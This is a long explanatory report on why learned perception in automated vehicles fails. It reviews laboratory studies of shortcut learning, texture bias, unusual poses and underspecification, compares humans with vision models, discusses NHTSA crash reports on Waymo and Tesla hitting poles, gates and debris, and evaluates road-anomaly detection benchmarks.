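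These are research systems, and companies rarely publish how their own trackers handle a change of label. A tester could check for label changes with a written requirement. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the Tempe crash to suggest requiring a system to give each new object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. Uber's system would have failed. But a system that labelled Herzberg a vehicle at first sight and never changed its output would pass, and could still predict that she would travel along the left lane. A looser version requiring the correct class in at least four frames out of five would catch that error, but only if the tester already knew what the object was.

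## Laboratory experiments on why learned vision fails where people succeed

Uber's log lists every label that its software gave Elaine Herzberg, but not why the software chose them. Crash investigators can rarely find out, because they have only one scene and cannot change it. Laboratory researchers can change one thing in a picture, such as an object's surface or angle, and see whether the label changes. Most early experiments used image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label. The classifiers had learned from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

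### Two rules that fit every training picture

The training loss rewards any feature that predicts the label, even a shortcut that works only in the training data.

Suppose engineers train a small network to detect trucks using 1,000 pictures. Half show a truck in the lane, always from behind, and half show an empty road. Two rules would classify every picture correctly. The first is to report a truck when a large solid body is on the road, and the second is to report one when two red lights appear side by side. The rules give different answers when a truck crosses the road, because its body is in the lane but its tail lights are out of view.

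Let *b* be +1 if the picture contains a large body and −1 if it does not, and let *r* be the same for red lights. The network learns two weights, *u* and *v*, and calculates

score for "truck" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*ub* + *vr*))

In every training picture *b* equals *r*, so the score depends only on the sum *u* + *v*. The table shows three networks whose weights add up to 4, so all three have the same loss.

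| *u* (body) | *v* (lights) | Truck from behind | Truck from the side | Bridge with two red lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 98% | 2% | 98% |

The last network would miss the crossing truck and brake for the bridge, so one shortcut can cause both kinds of error.

The starting values of *u* and *v* determine which of these networks training produces, because each step changes both by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Engineers normally set those starting values at random. When one feature has a stronger signal, training gives it more weight. If the lights register three times as strongly as the body (*r* = ±3), each step changes *v* three times as much as *u*. With both starting at zero, the network reaches the same 98% score with *u* = 0.4 and *v* = 1.2, but gives the side-on truck only 4%.

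Adding one picture of a side-on truck to the training set would break the tie only weakly. The network that relies entirely on lights would have a loss of about 4 on that picture, which would raise its average loss by just 0.004.

Real networks have millions of weights and can use many more features, including the background. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) cites earlier work in which networks could predict an object's category even after researchers had removed the object from the picture. Object detectors also learn which objects usually appear together, and in what positions, even though they must also locate each object, according to *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors* (2021).

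### Texture, angle and surroundings

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks rely more on an object's shape or on its texture, such as fur or skin. They used software to give one object the texture of another, and made 1,280 of these pictures in 16 categories. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers followed the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard network at the time. ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin an Indian elephant, for example.

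Networks can learn to rely on texture because it is nearly enough to classify ImageNet pictures. The researchers also tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to contain an object's outline. Its top five guesses still included the right label for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50. They then repainted every picture in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. When they trained and tested the restricted network on these pictures, it reached only 10%. A full ResNet-50 trained on them followed shape 81% of the time, so the reliance on texture came largely from the training pictures rather than the network's design.

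Later work has weakened the claim about texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the altered pictures had the new texture across the background as well as the object, which gave texture an unfair advantage. People had also answered by clicking on icons that showed shapes. Burgert's team instead removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 kept 80% of its normal accuracy when the team smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys small shapes. People kept 76% on the shuffled pictures, and a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%.

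Many of the 2018 pictures are also hard to recognise. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that when networks could choose from all their labels, they named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. The resulting shape share, 4 ÷ (4 + 21) = 16%, suggests a strong preference for texture but leaves out the three quarters of cases in which the networks recognised neither. The safest conclusion is that older networks relied too heavily on small details, whether these are called texture or local shape. Training methods can reduce this reliance. For example, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that using language during training made small networks rely more on shape.

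An object's angle can matter more than its texture. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, including school buses and fire trucks, at random positions and angles on a plain background. Google's Inception-v3 classifier correctly labeled a median of 3.09% of the pictures. Turning an object by as little as 8 degrees could change its label.

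More training examples helped only with the objects they showed. When Alcorn's team trained another network, AlexNet, on unusual poses, its error rate on the same objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but it was still wrong 89.2% of the time on seven objects it had not trained on. The network had apparently learned what the training objects look like from many angles, but not how rotation changes an object's appearance in general.

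A random angle often puts a bus on its roof or its nose, so the 3.09% figure exaggerates the problem for ordinary traffic. When the researchers kept the objects upright and turned them in steps of 30 degrees, which included side views, Inception-v3 was right 83% of the time. That figure may be too high, because they had chosen their 30 computer models of objects partly for doing well on this check. Still, a side-on truck was probably not a very unusual view for a network trained on ImageNet. It would have been far more unusual for the Mobileye chip in the Williston car, which had learned from the backs of vehicles. Alcorn and colleagues wrote that the white truck in that crash might have been outside the training distribution, and their caution seems justified.

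An object's surroundings can also affect whether a detector recognizes it. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted objects from some photographs into others. When they moved an elephant around a picture of a living room, a leading detector missed it in some places and labelled it a chair in another. The detector also sometimes stopped detecting cups and books elsewhere in the room.

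Across 29 pictures, the pasted object changed the detection of other objects at 20.6% of the positions tested, by a fairly loose measure, partly because it sometimes covered them. When it did not overlap any of them, the figure was 4.5%. That is a small share, but a person would not normally stop seeing a cup because an elephant was across the room.

A detector can make such errors because it calculates each label from the object's surroundings as well as the object itself. In one picture, a detector labelled a partly hidden cat a zebra. Blanking out everything outside the box around the cat did not correct the label, but also blanking out the background inside the box changed it to "cat". When the researchers then filled the area outside the box with random noise, the label became "dog". Pasting also leaves unnaturally sharp edges, and Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledged that these may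 have caused some of the errors.

ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this problem by using real photographs. Its pictures of objects such as chairs and teapots vary more in rotation, scale and contrast than ImageNet's. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), 18,574 of these pictures belong to the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Leading classifiers did about 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

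*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) objects that this test gave classifiers whole cluttered scenes instead of just the object they were meant to name. The criticism is fair, since classifying the objects in isolation made the drop substantially smaller. That result also suggests that much of the difficulty came from the surroundings. A car can't avoid this difficulty, because its detector has to process the whole road scene.

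### Equal scores, different behaviour

The three networks in the toy example would get the same score on any test with pictures like the training ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that this is common in practice. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many networks that perform about equally well on new examples from the same source. One of these networks may also work well on examples from other sources, but the process has no way to select it.

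With underspecification, one network can have a flaw that another with the same score lacks. In the more familiar problem, a shortcut in the training data improves the score, so every network trained on that data tends to have the same flaw. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious patches. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have drawn on information missing from the picture, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse.

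D'Amour's team looked for underspecification by training the same kind of network several times, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed that sets the starting weights. They compared the networks on stress tests, which use examples chosen or altered to check a particular ability. The networks performed about equally on ordinary tests but differently on the stress tests. The team found this in every application it studied, including computer vision, medical imaging and language.

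A carmaker could face the same problem. If side-on trailers appear in one picture in 100,000, a random test set of 10,000 pictures has about a 90% chance of containing none. Two versions of a detector could then get the same test score even if one finds every crossing trailer and the other finds none. When the carmaker retrains the detector for a software update, its response to crossing trailers could change without affecting the overall score. This is an extrapolation, since D'Amour and colleagues did not test car software, but nothing about driving obviously prevents it.

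### What newer models can do

Some of the gaps these experiments revealed have closed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on heavily altered pictures, and the best models matched or beat the best people. Some pictures were mosaics made of other images, and others had stickers or geometric shapes covering much of the object. The researchers designed these alterations because large collections of web pictures already include ordinary blur and noise, so a good score on blurred or noisy pictures no longer shows that a model can handle something new. The nineteen people who took the same kind of test had 2.5 seconds to view each picture and could earn a bonus for doing well.

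Models have also improved at recognising shape. In 2018 people were much better than networks at recognising objects from black silhouettes. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 newer models on 80 silhouettes and compared their answers with those people gave in the 2018 research. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people. The people saw each picture for only 0.3 seconds, so the models' lead might shrink if people had more time.

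Results on unusual poses are mixed. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues showed people and models 147 pictures of 51 objects, some upright and some rotated. The task was to choose between two labels for each picture, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
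| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Raw accuracy understates the gap between the networks and people, because guesses are right half the time. A viewer that recognises a share *k* of the pictures and guesses on the rest has an accuracy of *k* + (1 − *k*) ÷ 2. By this estimate, the five vision networks recognised only 34% of the rotated objects, while people with no time limit recognised 98%. But Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people, so the problem is not inherent to learned vision. It is unclear why Gemini did so well, but it might work differently from the others or have seen more objects from odd angles in training.

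All of the language models in that table are now old, but models from 2026 still have trouble with a related task, recognising the layout of a scene from a new viewpoint. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), the task was to pick the one picture out of four that showed the same scene, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. After the viewpoint had turned by 135 degrees, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 10% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 15%, compared with 85% for a person. The human figures are rough because they come from a single set of 100 answers, but the difference is very large.

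Other tests also show large gaps between people and models. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 visual puzzles (10.6%) in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), while three people averaged 96.1%. The puzzles, such as counting the separate regions in a picture, require repeated looking. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 93.3% for people and 69.2% for the best model on illusions and visual oddities.

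Unexpected combinations of objects still cause errors, as the elephant in the living room did. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) tests models on pictures that break the usual associations between things. Llama 3.2 11B, a fairly small and old model, named only 31.75% of the objects correctly.

Models improve quickly, so some of these scores may soon be out of date. Overall, models have caught up with people at naming an object in a distorted picture, but often not at working out how a scene is arranged. A car's software needs both abilities, because it must recognise a truck and also work out which way the truck is facing and how much of the lane it blocks.

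### Whether models make the same mistakes as people

Two viewers with the same accuracy can fail on entirely different pictures. Researchers measure this with error consistency, written κ. They count how often two viewers are both right or both wrong, and correct for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two viewers who are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is 0.09 ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and a κ of 0 means their errors are no more alike than expected by chance.

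On silhouettes, 34 models were more accurate than people, but only four of them made errors as similar to people's as people's errors are to each other. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. The other 30 reached a median of 78% of the similarity between people's errors. But on the viewpoint task in *4MT-VLM*, κ averaged 0.18 between pairs of models and only 0.05 between the models and the person. Ten of the person's 14 wrong choices were the closest alternative to the correct answer, while the models' mistakes were spread almost evenly among the wrong answers.

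Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people rely more on an object's overall structure and networks more on its details. All five vision networks labelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its legs resemble matches. People who saw a jellyfish for 40 milliseconds often mistook it for a lampshade, while the networks, which could use the fine pattern on its body, identified it correctly. The researchers formed this interpretation by looking through examples after the experiment, so it is only a plausible hypothesis.

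Error patterns matter for a car with a human supervisor. If the detector and the driver each miss a share *m* of hazards, the share that both miss is

*m*² + κ × *m*(1 − *m*)

If the driver and the system each miss 2% of hazards (*m* = 2%), they both miss 0.04% of hazards when κ is 0, but about 1% when κ is 0.5. An attentive driver is therefore a better backup for a system whose mistakes are unlike human ones. But these mistakes are also harder to anticipate. A driver who can clearly see a fire truck has little reason to suspect that the car has not detected it.

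Adding a second network may help less. On poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence, AlexNet and ResNet-50 had median error rates above 99%. All three networks learned from ImageNet, so their training probably had similar gaps. Two camera networks trained on the same driving data could easily fail on the same scenes too.

### Objections to the comparison

People also miss hazards when they look away, fail to notice a camouflaged object or drive into low sun. Laboratory experiments leave out most of these conditions. Participants sit in front of a screen and know that a picture is coming, so their scores overestimate how well people do on the road. The experiments also don't measure the advantage a camera has because it is never distracted. They therefore can't show whether a car with learned vision is safer than a human driver. They can still help explain why a detector fails,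 because a network that has learned the wrong feature may miss an object in plain view.

Another complaint is that researchers choose conditions that favour one side. Many studies show people a picture for a fraction of a second and then cover it with a pattern, partly to make the comparison with a network's single pass more equal. This can hide people's advantage. At 40 milliseconds, people in Ollikka's experiment did about as badly on rotated objects as the vision networks. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) explains that people take longer to recognise an object the further it is from upright, whereas an ordinary network does the same amount of calculation for every picture. For driving, a generous time limit seems fairer. The Williston truck was probably in view for several seconds, and people in Ollikka's experiment needed two seconds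 on average when they had no limit.

The choice of pictures can bias the comparison against networks. Ollikka's team selected nearly half of its rotated pictures because another network, EfficientNet, had failed on them. This widened the gap between networks and people but doesn't fully explain it, because on the pictures that EfficientNet got right, the five vision networks averaged 80% while people were still close to 100%.

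Naming an object is also a stricter test than driving requires. In the experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, Inception-v3 labelled one picture of a fire truck a fireboat with 98% confidence. A car that made this mistake should still brake if it detected something large in the way. Counting every wrong name as a failure can therefore make a network seem more dangerous than it is. But the wrong name mattered in the Tempe crash, because Uber's software used it to predict where Herzberg would go.

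### From photographs to cars

None of these experiments compared people with a car's own software on the same road scenes, so applying their results to driving is an inference, and it is stronger for some results than for others.

Detectors in cars should learn shortcuts in the same way, because carmakers train them by reducing a similar loss. There is also some evidence that these failures carry over from classifiers to detectors. Of the poses that fooled the classifier Inception-v3, 75.5% also fooled YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different set of pictures. A larger share fooled other classifiers.

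The error rates probably do not apply to cars. Carmakers train on road scenes, which contain many more trucks than ImageNet. Cars also receive a stream of images, so a detector that fails at one angle may succeed a moment later. A lidar can measure a trailer that the camera network fails to recognize. However, the car must find the object in a crowded scene, without the two suggested labels that Ollikka's viewers had.

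Tests of general vision-language models are only indirect evidence about cars. A chatbot's failure to count regions in a drawing, for example, is weak evidence about whether a robotaxi can detect a parked truck. Waymo uses a vision-language model for unusual scenes, but has adapted it to driving and combined it with other components.

Carmakers rarely publish analyses of why their detectors fail, so outsiders can seldom check whether a shortcut contributed to a particular crash. An investigator with access to the detector could test this directly and fairly easily using Alcorn and colleagues' method. The investigator would render a trailer across a road, turn it a few degrees at a time, and record the angle at which the detector's score fell below the car's confidence threshold. Repeating the test with different paint, skies and gaps beneath the trailer would help distinguish between the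 explanations proposed after the Williston crash.

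## Judging debris, poles, chains and gates

Most of the laboratory experiments tested whether models could name an object, but a driver can respond to a dark lump in the lane without knowing what it is. Ladders, mattresses and sheets of plastic fall off trucks, and no carmaker can label examples of everything that might. A car should avoid a concrete block even if its training data contained none, and it should not brake hard on a motorway for a plastic bag.

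### What hitting it would do

The software has to work out whether something is there, what it is, and how much harm hitting it would do. It can get one of these right and another wrong. Identifying the object matters most when it is small and might be soft.

The damage depends mainly on speed, on the object's mass and on whether it is loose or fixed. If a car of mass *M* hits a loose object of mass *m* and carries it along, the energy available to bend and break things is

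energy = ½ × (*M* × *m* ÷ (*M* + *m*)) × *v*²

When a 2,000 kg car hits something at 65 mph, about 21 joules go into the crash if the object is a loose 50-gram bag, and about 8,300 joules if it is a loose 20 kg concrete block. A pole set in the ground behaves like an object of enormous mass, so nearly all of the car's own energy goes into the crash, about 840,000 joules at 65 mph. At 5 mph that energy is only about 5,000 joules, so hitting a pole that can be deadly at 65 mph may only lead to an expensive repair.

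Sensors don't measure mass, so the software has to estimate the harm of a collision based on what the object might be. In an invented example, hitting a wooden board might do as much harm as 50 unnecessary stops, and hitting a concrete block as much as 1,000.

| What the object might be | Probability | Harm if hit | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Wooden board | 8% | 50 | 4 |
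| Concrete block | 2% | 1,000 | 20 |

The expected harm of driving on equals that of 24 unnecessary stops, so the car should brake even though the object is probably a bag. This is the same reasoning as the threshold rule for bridges and signs. A system that used only the most likely label would drive into the object, but ignoring it is safe only if the chance of concrete is below 0.1%. That standard is hard for a detector to meet, so a gentler response, such as easing off or moving over, is often better. It does less harm than a full stop, so weaker evidence can justify it.

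### The pole in a Phoenix alley

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi was pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona, when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. A utility pole is neither rare nor hard to see, so this seems like an odd thing for a car with lidar to hit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that all had to be true for such a collision:

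- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard edge between it and the driveable surface
- the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score"
- the pole was in the car's intended path, for example while the car was pulling over
- nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep away.

Waymo did not define the damage score or give its value. The name suggests an estimate of the harm from hitting an object. If so, the system detected something but scored it too low to avoid, which is a different error from failing to detect it. It may have misclassified the pole as something soft, such as a plant, or the score may have been low because the car was moving slowly. Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank.

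The other three conditions help explain how such an error could go unnoticed. Suppose the software underrates one pole in 100, the map lacks an edge at one in 200, one in 50 is in the car's path, and half have nothing else nearby. If these are independent, the car hits

0.01 × 0.005 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0000005

or one pole in two million. The scoring error would be 20,000 times as common as the collisions it causes. An engineer who counted only collisions would conclude that the software judged poles very well, whereas one who checked the scores themselves would find the problem in an afternoon.

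Waymo updated the software in all 672 cars by 3 June and had every car using a corrected map by 6 June. The Drive (2024) described the software change as giving telephone poles a higher damage score, though Waymo's filing refers only to a better response to poles and similar permanent objects. The map is the more dependable remedy for poles because they stay in place, but it can't help with a block of concrete that has just fallen off a truck.

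A car should also avoid some objects that would barely damage it. In the summer of 2026, a passenger in a driverless Tesla Robotaxi in Austin filmed it creeping forward, backing up, and then driving through a row of plastic posts that marked off an extension of the kerb. TechRadar's *Tesla Robotaxi crashes into bollards as Cybercab public testing looms* suggests that the car's mapping was at fault, because the posts had been there since at least February 2024. The hesitation makes it more likely that the car detected the posts and misjudged them, although it is unclear whether a remote operator approved the manoeuvre. Flexible posts do little harm to a car, but people may be standing behind them, and an estimate of damage to the car would leave out that risk.

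### Chains, gates and spikes

A chain across a driveway is hard to detect at all. At 30 metres, lidar scan lines 0.1 degrees apart are 5 centimetres apart, so a taut chain 1 centimetre thick could easily hang between two of them. At the same distance, the chain would be two thirds of a pixel thick in the image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. Its weight is also a misleading guide to the danger of hitting it, because a chain that weighs only a few kilograms may be held in place by its posts.

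Waymo's cars have also hit gates, which are much larger. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and wrote to the company that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". A year later, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company attributed the collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers to how its system had detected the object or how it had responded, which covers almost every possible explanation. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions from December 2022 to April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None caused an injury.

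The recall did not change how the cars drove, because Waymo had finished installing the new software in December 2024, more than four months before it decided on a recall. Waymo wrote that this version "significantly reduced" the likelihood of hitting barriers, but gave no rate and no figures on whether the cars now stopped more often for things they could safely pass. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reported that NHTSA closed the wider investigation in July 2025, citing both recalls. By then NHTSA had 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*.

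In one collision, the car had plainly detected the gate. NHTSA's *Report 30270-9561* (2024) describes a Waymo in Los Angeles that stopped for a closed gate arm. The arm rose to let another vehicle through, and when the Waymo then tried to proceed, the Waymo and the arm collided at 4 mph. The car needed to predict that an arm that rises for one vehicle may come down before the next gets through, and better sensors would not have helped with that.

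In another case, a Waymo in Gilbert, Arizona, came to a closed gate at the entrance to an apartment complex, with an open exit lane beside it. NHTSA's *Report 30270-7048* (2024) records that the car encountered, at 2 mph, the spikes that stop cars from entering through that lane. Such spikes ruin the tyres of a car driving in but are harmless to one driving out, so the right damage score for "spikes" depends on the car's direction.

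A car should sometimes hit a gate. In November 2026, a Waymo in San Diego stopped on a railway crossing just as the barriers came down. Its two passengers got out, and the empty car reversed through the lowered barrier, breaking the barrier and its rear window, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*. A human driver trapped on the tracks would be right to do the same, since a broken window is far better than being hit by a train. The car's serious mistake was stopping on the crossing, and the transit operator opened an investigation into why it did.

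### Gate arms and occupancy prediction

Teslas have also hit parking gates while using Actually Smart Summon. The feature lets an owner call the car across a car park with a phone, and the owner must watch the car and stop it if necessary. NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.6 million cars in January 2025 and closed it on 3 April 2026. The agency found 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, and no injuries. The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards.

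Incidents occurred in well under 1% of several million sessions, and NHTSA closed the case because they were rare and minor. The agency also found that incidents happened when owners did not have a complete view around the car in the app, so the owners, who were meant to be the backup, sometimes could not see the obstacle either.

In one case, the car did not yield to a gate arm across a garage exit, and the owner did not stop it. Tesla responded in February 2025 with an update that added what NHTSA calls a "high-fidelity occupancy determination network". Occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates the probability that each one contains something solid. Engineers can get the correct answers for training from lidar measurements or from many camera views of the same place, so nobody has to name the objects. A conventional detector learns to treat a ladder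 as background if it is unlabelled in the training data, whereas an occupancy network represents ladders, gate arms and trailers all as filled cells.

Cell size matters a great deal for thin objects. A region 100 metres long, 40 metres wide and 4 metres high contains 250,000 cells if each is 40 centimetres across, and 16 million if each is 10 centimetres across. A gate arm 10 centimetres thick fills about 6% of each large cell it passes through, and a chain 1 centimetre thick fills about 0.05%. If cells count as filled in the training data only when they are mostly solid, both objects are missing from the data. If any solid material is enough, the gate arm appears four times as thick as it is, and the car may avoid gaps that it could drive through. Smaller cells reduce both errors but require much more computation. Tesla's "high-fidelity" network may well use small cells, but NHTSA's summary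 does not give their size.

A filled cell also does not show what fills it, so a sheet of plastic and a slab of concrete of the same shape would produce the same map. Because the map covers only the present, it does not show where a moving gate arm will be in two seconds. In November 2025, Tesla added object detections from a separate neural network to Smart Summon. NHTSA did not explain why, but the addition suggests that marking space as filled was not quite enough and that recognising the object still helped.

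### Debris on the road

Low objects are a particular problem because a car can safely drive over some of them. In September 2025, two men set out from San Diego to cross the United States in a Tesla Model Y with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) switched on. About 60 miles into the trip, the car hit a metal ramp at 75 mph, according to CleanTechnica's *Coast-to-Coast Tesla Full Self-Driving Trip Comes With $22,000 Bill After 60 Miles* (2025). That article and Dnistran's *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive* (2025) both put the repair bill at $22,000.

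Carscoops reported that the ramp was in view for about eight seconds. A car at 75 mph covers 268 metres in that time and needs 115 metres to stop at 0.5 g, but the ramp may have been too small in the image to recognise while the car could still stop. If it was 10 centimetres high, it would have been less than two pixels tall at 115 metres in a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. The 2.5-centimetre steel plate in the US test for false braking would be less than half a pixel tall at that distance. At 50 metres, the ramp would be four pixels tall and the plate one, which makes them easier to tell apart, but the car would be only 1.5 seconds away. It could no longer stop, although it might still steer around the ramp.

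The men in the car did not react in time either, but that doesn't entirely excuse the system. Jalopnik notes that when Edmunds tested the then-latest software in a 2026 Model Y, the car would not avoid debris and the tester had to steer around it, so the ramp incident looks less like bad luck.

Robotaxis also hit debris, and Waymo's reports to NHTSA describe several cases from the first half of 2026. Sometimes the car had very little time to react. In San Mateo, California, debris flew over the median of a motorway and landed in the car's lane. The car began to slow but hit it at 63 mph, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-14629* (2026). NHTSA's *Report 30270-15510* (2026) describes a metal pipe in Los Angeles that entered the car's lane from the other side of the road. A human driver would probably have hit these objects too.

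NHTSA's *Report 30270-15076* (2026) describes a car in Phoenix that started to move left around debris at 20 mph but hit it with its front right side. The system had evidently classified it as something to avoid, so the error was probably in locating the debris's edge or in turning too late.

Other reports mention no reaction. A Waymo in Austin drove its right-hand tyres over a flat wooden object at 20 mph and had to be towed, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13982* (2026). Cars also ran over debris at 45 mph in Mesa, Arizona (NHTSA, *Report 30270-15157*, 2026), and at 35 mph in Los Angeles (NHTSA, *Report 30270-14705*, 2026). All three collisions happened between 2 and 6 a.m., when there is little light for the cameras. Lidar doesn't need ambient light, but low objects return few of its pulses. A car needs about 41 metres to stop from 45 mph at 0.5 g. At that distance, lidar scan lines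 separated by 0.1 degrees are 7 centimetres apart, so a plank 5 centimetres high could fall between them.

Alternatively, the cars may have detected these objects, judged them harmless and driven over them. Waymo's narratives don't include what the software detected, so an outsider can't tell which happened. The narratives also can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody has to report debris that a car drives around. By late November 2026 Waymo had suspended driving on motorways, where debris is most dangerous, but it did so because its cars had entered closed lanes (Engadget, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

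### Scoring what looks unfamiliar

An anomaly score measures how unlike the training data something looks. A detector's ordinary confidence score often doesn't measure this, because it isn't reliably low for unfamiliar objects.

Suppose a network reduces each patch of an image to a single number. Road patches average 0 and vehicle patches average 6, both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two kinds are equally common. A fallen mattress gives a value of 12. The density of each bell curve at a distance *d* from its middle is proportional to e^(−*d*²/2), which for the mattress is e^(−18) for vehicles (*d* = 6) and e^(−72) for road (*d* = 12). The mattress fits both classes very poorly, but it fits "vehicle" better by a factor of e^54, so a classifier that must choose between the two would label it a vehicle with almost 100% confidence.

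The density itself reveals the problem. A value of 12 is about 66 million times less likely than a typical vehicle value. Adding up the density over all known classes, each weighted by how common it is, gives

*p*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*x* | class) × *P*(class)

and a low *p*(*x*) means that nothing in the training data looked like this. Open-set detection adds a threshold. Objects with a high enough anomaly score get the label "unknown", and everything else gets one of the known classes.

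*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to real street scenes. The method passes each picture through two large pretrained networks and learns what the resulting features look like for each of 19 familiar classes, such as road and car. It then gives each small patch an anomaly score based on its *p*(*x*). Scores for single patches are noisy, so a third network, SAM3, divides the picture into segments and the method averages the score over each one. Finally, SAM3 identifies road, pavement, terrain, vegetation and sky, and the method sets the anomaly score of those areas to the lowest value in the picture, which removes false alarms such as a drawing on the road surface.

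None of this would have helped with the Phoenix pole, because poles are common in street scenes and should get a low anomaly score. An unfamiliar object is not necessarily dangerous, and a car needs to respond to a familiar pole while ignoring an unfamiliar drawing on the tarmac.

### Scores on road-obstacle benchmarks

Researchers test these methods on pictures in which people have marked every pixel of the unusual objects. Lost and Found, from 2016, focuses on small hazards in the road, and Fishyscapes, from 2021, includes a version of it. SegmentMeIfYouCan, also from 2021, has one track for small obstacles on the road surface and one for larger anomalies anywhere in the scene. ISSU, from 2025, is larger. Researchers usually train a method on ordinary street pictures, so the test objects fall outside its known classes.

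There are two common measures. Average precision is the share of flagged pixels that really are unusual, averaged over all detection rates, and 100% is perfect. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary pixels that the method flags when its threshold is low enough to find 95% of the unusual ones. Delić and colleagues report these results for their method, trained on the street scenes of the Cityscapes collection:

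| Benchmark | Average precision | Ordinary pixels flagged at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles on the road | 95.5% | 0.04% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, larger anomalies | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| ISSU, road obstacles (still pictures) | 93.8% | 1.7% |
| ISSU, road anomalies (still pictures) | 32.1% | 16.9% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found (validation set) | 81.3% | 11.0% |

The top row is the best result among the methods compared, but it doesn't mean the problem is nearly solved. A picture of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels has about 2.1 million pixels, so a false-positive rate of 0.04% could produce roughly 840 false pixels. A box 30 centimetres across at 100 metres covers only 36 pixels in a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, so the false pixels could cover as much of the picture as 23 such boxes. Many of them would probably be scattered along edges, though, where later software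 could discard them.

Counting pixels also favours large, nearby objects. If a test picture contains one object of 10,000 pixels and one of 36, a method can miss the small one and still find 99.6% of the unusual pixels. Results are therefore much worse when methods are scored on whole objects. On OoDIS, a benchmark that requires methods to outline each object separately, Delić and colleagues' method had an average precision of 41.7% for road obstacles and 32.6% for Lost and Found, the best results in their comparison. The figures rise to 66.7% and 51.6% when the outlines are judged less strictly.

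Judging a method by a single score can also hide one of the two errors. On ISSU's video frames of road anomalies, an earlier method called UNO had a higher average precision than *SAFe*, 37.2% against 28.7%. But when set to find 95% of the unusual pixels, UNO also flagged 92.4% of the ordinary ones, while *SAFe* flagged 20.4%. A car using UNO at that setting would treat almost the whole scene as an obstacle.

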